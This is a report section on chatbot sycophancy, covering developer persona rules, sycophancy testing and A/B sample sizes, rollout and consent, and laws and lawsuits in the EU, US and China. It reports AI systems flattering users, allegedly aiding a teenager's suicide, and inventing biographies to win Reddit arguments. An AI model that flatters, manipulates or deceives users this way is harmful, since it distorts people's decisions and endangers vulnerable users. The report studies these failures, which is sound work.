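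Anderson and colleagues worry that political and moral views could "seep in" through repeated exposure, as words may have done. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but people have more reason to resist a new opinion than a new synonym. A short game in Yakura and colleagues' experiment changed people's word choice in about a third of cases, while the covert arguments in Velez and colleagues' trial barely moved attitudes. These results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that beliefs spread as easily as vocabulary.

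Some words carry a point of view, so someone who starts to say "death tax" instead of "estate tax" may also start to see the tax differently. The earlier experiments with slanted writing assistants found changes in opinion by asking participants what they thought. To test for a link between wording and belief in everyday use, researchers would need to record the same people's words and beliefs before and after they began to use a chatbot.

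Vocabulary may also become less useful for tracing a chatbot's influence. "Delve" was easy to track because one model dominated the market for about 18 months and its word choices were unusually distinctive. GPT-5 has few such quirks, and people now use chatbots from several companies. A model that writes more like its users could still influence what they think, but that influence would be harder to detect in their speech.

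## How developers choose, test and change a default persona

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each written down at least part of what they want their models' default persona to be like. A public document helps outsiders tell whether a flattering answer is a fault or what the company intended. The company still has to train a model to follow the document and check that the training worked.

### What the governing documents ask for

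OpenAI has changed its Model Spec several times since 2024. In the February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI told the assistant not to "just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and to push back politely when a request went against the user's interests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when the rules "Do not lie" and "Be warm" conflict, the model should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies that would amount to sycophancy.

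Most of the rules are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Tone can shift with the conversation, so a user who jokes may get jokes back. Truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit request, so a user who sounds certain of a false claim should still get a correction. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among these defaults, so users can presumably ask for uncritical encouragement.

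On influence at scale, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. It says it doesn't intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the model should discuss politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule against targeted manipulation of political views.

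The promise about system messages would rule out an instruction like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa. But it covers only what the company does on purpose. A slant from the training data wouldn't break it, and neither would flattery caused by a badly weighted reward signal.

In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and not to foster reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and help people reason for themselves. Anthropic argues that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is close to the argument about shared errors, although every user also gets the habit of balance from the same source.

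Microsoft's 37-page code of conduct, released on 14 September 2026, is still a draft, and the company wants it to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Its best-known provisions forbid models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. These provisions deal with human control of models and don't address how models influence people. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, so it wouldn't necessarily govern a Copilot answer from another company's model.

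Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses whether its most advanced models could "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", and rates the risk to national security or public safety from low to critical. This might identify a model capable of running a propaganda campaign, but a persona that made hundreds of millions of people slightly more confident, with no strategy behind it, could get a low rating.

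### Who writes the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The public can comment through feedback forms, and OpenAI says many changes came from public feedback. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, and the company also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

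The public can therefore comment, but each company decides what to do with the comments. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) objects that a few developers and researchers set the norms for hundreds of millions of people. Much of the earlier training relied on ratings from fewer than 100 people, which the paper calls a "tyranny of the crowdworker".

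More raters wouldn't necessarily solve this. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let millions of users influence ChatGPT, and in April 2025 their ratings helped make it more flattering. Someone may like a particular compliment and still think a chatbot shouldn't flatter people. Afterward, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into its default persona. Asking a representative group to discuss the rules would measure their considered opinions better than counting clicks, but the company would still have to say in advance how closely it would follow the group's conclusions.

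### From the written target to a tested model

OpenAI's spec usually describes behaviour the company expects to achieve within about three months, so its models are bound to fall short in places. Other gaps are accidental. Training can teach a model the wrong habit, or the right habit in a way that doesn't carry over from practice conversations to new ones.

In April 2025 OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer its models away from sycophancy, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. GPT-5 later flattered users less than GPT-4o when researchers tested both in ChatGPT. But the reward signal behind the goblins was active months after the promise, which suggests that OpenAI could still miss a side effect of rewarding personality.

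OpenAI also promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report published at the model's launch in August 2025, included such a test. On conversations resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower means less sycophantic. OpenAI did not publish a cutoff score for release, so outsiders can't tell whether the test could have blocked the launch.

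The company has published its broader test of whether models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before replying, gives each answer five scores from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is at least 6.

| Model | Answers that followed the Model Spec |
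|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, although part of it is because older models were tested against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The two-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it graded its own answers, and a grader may favour answers that resemble its own.

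For a default persona, the test's main weakness is that it has fewer than three conversations for each point in the document, so it would probably miss a modest rise in sycophancy. Guo and Wolfe themselves call it a "low-resolution view" and say the conversations are mostly simple and everyday. OpenAI runs separate tests for sycophancy, personality and style.

Outside researchers have built a similar test. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also notes that OpenAI disclosed little about its behaviour tests after the April 2025 incident.

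OpenAI's most important promise was about the next step, expert testing. In May 2025 it said it would consider blocking a launch because of a model's personality, even if testers had only an impression that something was wrong and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour. OpenAI could show that it has kept the first promise by describing a launch it delayed because of testers' doubts, but its 2026 account of the Model Spec contains no such case.

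### How large an A/B test has to be

OpenAI promised to improve its A/B tests as well. Better questions would help, since ratings don't measure whether people made worse decisions. But a test can miss a rare harm even if it's designed to measure it.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new persona increases the share of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, which was about 1 in 1,300 for Claude. The number of conversations it needs in each group is approximately:

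n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the rate with the old persona and p₂ the rate with the new one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. For a 20% increase, p₁ is 1/1,300, or 0.000769, and p₂ is 1.2/1,300, or 0.000923. The formula gives about 560,000 conversations per group.

With groups of that size, the developer would expect about 431 severe cases under the old persona and 517 under the new one. With 10,000 conversations per group, it would expect about 8 and 9. It would then have around a 7% chance of detecting the increase, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

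The number depends heavily on how common the harm is and how well the developer can measure it:

| What the developer is looking for | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| A 20% rise from 1 in 1,300 conversations | 560,000 conversations |
| The same, if each user has ten conversations with a correlation of 0.05 between them | 810,000 conversations |
| The same, if the classifier also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 conversations | 890,000 conversations |
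| A 20% rise in sycophancy, from 9% of guidance conversations | 4,300 guidance conversations |
| A 20% rise in a failure that occurs in one in five answers to a set of hard prompts | 1,700 answers |

The last row shows why developers collect hard prompts. A test with conversations that often provoke sycophancy can detect a change quickly, without exposing any users to it. But it finds only the kinds of failure the developer thought to include, and an improvement on hard prompts may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

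The largest companies can mostly choose how big to make an A/B test. If ChatGPT handles 250 million conversations a day, as in the earlier estimate, a group of 1% of users would produce 560,000 conversations in under six hours. A group of 0.01% would take more than three weeks to produce that many. OpenAI says only that it tests new versions on "a small number" of users. A company with 100,000 conversations a day would have to include all of them in the test for 11 days.

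Six hours would still be too short to judge a persona, because attachment can take weeks to develop. A developer needs a large sample of users to find rare harms and needs to follow some of them for weeks.

### Releasing a persona and taking it back

The faulty update reached everyone within two days, but none of the reforms that OpenAI promised in May 2025 concerned the speed of a release. If a company gave a new persona to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, it could compare them with everyone else at each stage and stop before most people were affected. However, a slower release also delays improvements, including safer answers to people in crisis.

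OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. It has announced at least one, on 15 August 2025, when it said it was making GPT-5 warmer after complaints that the model was too formal. It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the change in GPT-5's behaviour that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* detected by early October. A public log would need the date of each change, the models and users it affected, and the test results before and after.

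Monitoring should catch what the earlier tests miss. OpenAI acknowledged that real use sometimes reveals problems with tone before its tests do, as happened with the goblins. A developer could run the same classifier on a fixed number of conversations every day and investigate any sudden change, rather than wait for complaints. This would work for sycophancy but not for the goblins, because nobody would have thought to build a classifier for them.

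If a new persona causes problems, changing the system prompt is the faster remedy and restoring the old model is the more reliable one. OpenAI did both in April 2025. Rolling back is easiest within days of the release, because after several months users have grown used to the new persona and bringing back the old one is another abrupt change.

### One persona or many

All these steps are for changing a single persona that everyone uses. A company could instead offer several presets, fit the persona to each user, or show several personas side by side.

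A single default persona is the easiest to test and criticise. The company can concentrate its testing on one version, and a journalist who opens a new account sees roughly what other new users see. But its errors reach everyone who uses it, and its assumptions may not suit every culture. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues give the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that described a mostly Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like.

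Presets let people choose a manner they like, and a company can still test each one. Users who find the default irritating can switch without explaining why. But a preset may attract few users, as Nerdy did, and its habits can still spread to the answers everyone else gets.

Letting users choose a persona can also make flattery more common. If a company offered flattering, neutral and challenging presets and users chose as they did in the earlier experiment, more than half would pick the flattering one. They couldn't see what the chatbot was leaving out, even though they might defend the choice as their own business, like their choice of friends.

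Developers could go further and fit the persona to each user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues define a personalised model as one whose next word depends on who the user is as well as on the conversation so far. They think that with such a model, someone who writes in a regional dialect could get a useful answer without rephrasing the question, a student could get explanations at the right level, and people with minority values wouldn't have to argue with a default that someone else designed. Users might also come to feel that the technology belonged to them.

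The same paper lists the risks, including dependence, loss of privacy and a narrower range of information. These risks depend partly on how the company learns what a user is like. If it infers this from their conversations, it may build a profile they never agreed to, and if it relies on their ratings, it may give them more and more of what they already believe. The people whom the default suits least would also have to do the most work to correct it.

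Fitting a persona to each user reduces shared error, but it can also remove the chatbot's benefit to individuals. In the earlier example, sharing one chatbot cut each person's typical error from 1 to about 0.82 but raised the error of the crowd's average to 0.2. If the company instead fitted the chatbot so closely that it repeated each user's own opinion, the error of the average would fall back to 0.001, but each person's error would return to 1. The chatbot would then be no help to someone deciding whether to have an operation. Users may also feel surer of their opinions, because a second adviser seems to agree.

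Private echo chambers are also harder to detect than shared mistakes. If two neighbours get opposite answers about the same local tax, each answer may look reasonable by itself. A company would have to compare answers across thousands of users to see the pattern, and a researcher with a new account would never see it. Earlier tests with memory profiles suggest that these echo chambers can form but are not inevitable.

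*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes showing several personas at once. Someone who asked whether to leave a secure job might see answers from a cautious adviser, an ambitious one and one who regretted leaving. It argues that a single polished answer looks finished, while conflicting answers give the user a reason to compare them and think. Unlike presets, this design would show people unwelcome views they hadn't asked for.

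The proposal comes from a review of other research and has not been tested in a user trial. The personas would normally run on the same model, so they might differ in tone but make the same factual mistake. Using models from different companies could add some variety, but users could still read only the answer they liked, and someone would have to decide which voices to include. A panel that always disagreed would also mislead people on questions such as whether vaccines cause autism.

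The case for letting users choose is strongest for the chatbot's manner, and weakest for facts and for judgements about who was in the wrong. A developer could let users choose how brief, formal or playful the answers are, while keeping one public standard for when the chatbot should correct a user. It could also let the chatbot remember a user's allergies and job, but test whether the chatbot still disagrees with that user as often as with a stranger. Offering several voices seems most useful for contested decisions that have no correct answer.

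This division resembles the Model Spec's distinction between tone and objectivity. It is harder to achieve in a trained model than to describe, because making a model warmer can also make it less accurate, so each preset would need its own tests. Some personal questions are also hard to divide this way. Advice about whether an elderly parent should move into a care home involves facts, manner and values at once.

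### Consent to experiments

An A/B test of a persona is an experiment on its users. When OpenAI describes its tests, it doesn't mention asking users for permission. Companies routinely A/B test the colour of a button, but a persona can influence whether someone apologises to a sister or stops taking a medicine.

An experiment on Reddit shows why people object to being tested without their knowledge. Researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the AI invented biographies to win arguments. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment, citing the topic's "high societal importance". The moderators objected to the psychological manipulation of their members. ChatGPT's users at least know they are talking to an AI, but they don't know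 that a company is comparing its effects on them with its effects on other users.

The best argument for testing without individual consent is that releasing a persona untested may do more harm. In the example above, a test large enough to detect the increase would cause about 86 additional severe cases. Releasing the same persona to everyone would cause about 38,000 a day if ChatGPT had 250 million daily conversations. Asking for consent would also change the sample. OpenAI promised an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some new versions early, but enthusiasts who volunteer may react differently from lonely people who use the app at night.

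Under either argument, a company could still tell all its users that it tests personas, let them opt out, and publish the results afterwards. It could exclude children and people who show signs of a crisis, and use simulated conversations to study how the new persona answers such users. It could also decide before the test how many additional cases would make it stop. Surveys about beliefs or relationships would need explicit consent anyway, because people would have to agree to answer them.

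### Notice before a persona disappears

Most users first lost access to GPT-4o the day OpenAI released GPT-5, but OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before its final withdrawal from ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI withdrew four other models the same day, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

People who are attached to a persona need time to adjust, and those who use it for work need time to test its replacement. A company could announce the date of the change, let users try the new persona alongside the old one, and help them save their instructions.

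But a longer notice period also exposes users for longer to a persona that may be harmful. Silberling reports that GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. The people most upset by its removal may include some of those it harmed most. A company could reasonably give little or no notice when it removes a dangerous fault like the one in April 2025, and several months when the replacement is just cheaper or more capable. If a persona is both harmful and much loved, the company might correct the sycophancy first and keep the familiar tone for a while.

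### What outside researchers would need

Researchers can already inspect the Model Spec and run OpenAI's published test prompts. Those tests measure a model's answers, which may differ greatly between the developer interface and ChatGPT. To test ChatGPT itself, researchers would need accounts with the same system prompt, safety filters and memory features as everyone else, and permission to send thousands of messages.

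Independent researchers studying effects on people would also need to know who received which persona and when. During a staged release, a company could run a survey the researchers had written and give them only each person's answers and group. This would protect privacy better than sharing conversation logs, and would provide the comparison group that was missing in April 2025. The researchers would need the right to publish unwelcome results, because a company with a veto might release only the reassuring ones.

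If a company withdraws a model completely, nobody outside the company can check whether its successor is less sycophantic or only seems so because the test changed. Keeping retired models available to approved researchers would take some computing power, but the company could still withdraw them from public use.

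## What the law asks of developers

A developer's published rules for its model's persona are mostly promises. The developer's legal duties come from AI regulations in the EU and China, a California law on companion chatbots, and older American laws on misleading claims and defective products. Of these, only China's rules deal directly with flattery.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. It binds companies that put such a system on the EU market and anyone who uses one professionally. The ban applies only if a system meets all four conditions:

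- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

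The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. It could therefore cover flattery that emerged by accident in training, although a company might argue that such flattery isn't "purposefully" manipulative.

Proving significant harm is probably the bigger obstacle. In the quarrel experiments, flattery made people less willing to apologise, which a regulator would struggle to call significant harm. The case would be stronger if a chatbot praised people for stopping a prescribed medicine.

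### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Secretly instructing a chatbot to favour one side in an election would fit this definition well, but an accidentally flattering persona would fit it poorly, as it would Microsoft's framework.

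Even so, the code limits which risks a signatory can leave out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its pre-release risk framework on 15 April 2025, less than two weeks before the flattering update. A company that follows the code has to assess that risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

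### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), describes its purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". The duties in the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), are narrower. Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California must:

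- tell users that it is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027.

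People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But none of these rules prohibits a chatbot from telling every adult user that their ideas are brilliant.

It is also unclear whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can do this for some people, though most use it for other purposes. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing doubt about whether general-purpose products are covered, partly because people can disagree about when a relationship is "sustained".

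### The attorneys general and consumer protection

State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy more directly. On 9 December 2025, a coalition of 42 wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* also lists Anthropic, Apple and Replika as recipients.

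The attorneys general warned in their letter that "sycophantic and delusional" answers may already be illegal. Their theory is that such answers are "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests (as summarised by Fox Rothschild, 2025). They also argued that state laws require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. They asked companies to test for these answers before release, accept independent audits and notify users who had received harmful ones. The letter created no new duties, and a court would have to decide whether the theory is right.

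States have since begun to sue AI developers. Early in 2026 Kentucky accused Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, of unfair and deceptive practices, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and Rinkerman (2026) describes that case as the first such lawsuit led by a state. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

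Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. No court has ruled on these allegations.

A state can usually challenge a misleading claim about a chatbot without proving that the claim injured a particular person, which makes these cases easier to bring. But this approach deals with what the company says about its chatbot, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less and leave the persona unchanged.

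The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

### Persona design as a product defect

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. The *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

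The persona is central to the alleged defect. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines blame "heightened sycophancy", constant availability and a design that kept conversations going. They also allege that OpenAI knew these features would endanger minors. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam broke its terms of use. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, the family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

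Adam died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the faulty update. The case therefore concerns GPT-4o's earlier persona, which OpenAI restored when it reversed the update.

The number of similar lawsuits has grown quickly. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) grouped 12 of them, including Raine, under one judge in February 2026. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

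The rulings so far have mostly been procedural. The February order did not address whether ChatGPT was defective. *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (Courthouse News) reports that a federal judge in a separate case let the claims proceed despite a related state lawsuit, without making a finding of fault.

OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerous design even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that these rules don't apply because ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts have already given conflicting answers to the same question about social media. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI proceed in Garcia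 v. Character Technologies, but the parties later agreed to settle.

Even if the families win that argument, they still have to prove causation. A jury would have to decide whether a less flattering chatbot would have changed what happened, and conversation logs and case reports have not been enough to settle that question. But the families' lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal tests and messages, so the lawsuits could produce evidence that outside researchers have never had.

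### China's rules on human-like services

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft covered any service that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people in China.

The draft would also have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, within privacy limits, and to intervene in extreme cases (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Companion services would have had to let users leave a conversation as soon as they asked.

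Five Chinese government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The final version is narrower, covering only "continuous" emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

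The final rules forbid companies from catering excessively to users or inducing dependency, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. This is the closest any of these laws comes to banning sycophancy. But a general assistant may fall outside the rules if its conversations aren't continuously emotional.

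On the day China's rules on AI companions took effect, the country's two largest AI platforms shut down the customised personas that millions of users had built relationships with, after only ten days' notice (Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*). A much smaller change distressed Replika's users, so a rule against dependency may have hurt some people who were already dependent.

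### What the rules would require in a case like April 2025

Suppose a developer released a similarly flattering update in December 2026 and withdrew it five days later. Suppose also that each rule in the table covers the chatbot.

| Rule | Before release | While the update is live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | No specific test, but the release is illegal if the system meets all four conditions | Stop offering it if it meets them | Possible fine |
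| EU code of practice | Assess harmful manipulation | Watch for serious incidents | Report serious incidents; the Commission may investigate |
| SB 243 | Publish a suicide-prevention protocol | Follow the protocol and remind minors to take breaks | Include crisis referrals in the annual report |
| State consumer law | Make no misleading claims about safety | Correct claims that have become misleading | Possible lawsuit by the state |
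| US product liability | Design with reasonable care and warn of known risks | Warn users of newly discovered risks | Pay compensation if a court finds the company liable |
| China's rules | Submit a safety assessment when launching the service | Avoid excessive catering and dependency | Possible penalties |

None of these rules explicitly requires developers to test for sycophancy before each update, a test OpenAI lacked in April 2025. China's ban and the threat of American lawsuits both give companies a reason to run one. The attorneys general asked for such tests in a letter, which is not legally binding.

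Another weakness is that the EU code gives companies up to 15 days to first report serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The April 2025 update lasted about five days. A report filed at the deadline could still help regulators investigate, but it would come too late to protect most users.

These rules also do not clearly require the company to contact people who received the faulty advice. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed the users affected in April 2025. OpenAI posted explanations on its website, but someone who had stopped taking a medicine that weekend might never have read them. The direct notice that the attorneys general requested would fill this gap, and companies already give similar notice after a data breach.

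Small effects on many people are the hardest for the law to address. If an update made a billion people slightly less willing to apologise, no one could prove they had lost a friend because of it. The EU code does cover effects on large populations, but only if someone classifies them as manipulation.

### Objections to regulating tone

American companies can argue that regulating a persona means regulating speech. A persona consists largely of words, and a government that penalized a company because its chatbot said "you're right" would be judging what the chatbot said. In a lawsuit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment can't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

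One reply is that these lawsuits concern design choices, such as training a model on users' approval, not opinions the company wanted to express. The judge in the Garcia case declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. This reply is weaker for sycophancy than for a missing age check, because sycophancy shows up only in what the chatbot says. Rules against false safety claims are easier to defend, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

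Critics can also object that nobody knows exactly what a rule against flattery would forbid. Measured rates of sycophancy range from 5% to 94% depending on the model and the test. A company afraid of being sued might make its chatbot cold, or have it criticise people who were in the right. Courts do apply broad standards such as "reasonable care", but they have had centuries of cases to work out what those mean.

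Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by regulating how companies test their models instead of the models' tone. They could require a company to publish its own definition of sycophancy, test each update against it, and report the results. The company might choose an easy test, but outsiders could see that.

The most serious danger is that a government could use such rules to control a model's opinions. China's rules ban certain political content as well as excessive catering to users. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University comparison based on the draft rules, approves of building social values into AI. The paper contrasts this approach with American laws that leave most choices to users and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide.

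The United States faces this temptation too. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met the government's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covered only government purchases, but it could affect other users because a company may not want to maintain a separate persona for one customer. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that governments can't interfere with private speech to impose their own idea of ideological balance.

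A rule could instead require a company to test whether its chatbot treats users consistently by giving it equally good letters from both sides, as in the earlier example of the street closure. A regulator wouldn't need an opinion on whether to close the street. The test works less well when one side has the facts wrong, because a chatbot that criticised accurate and inaccurate letters about vaccines equally would be consistent but misleading.
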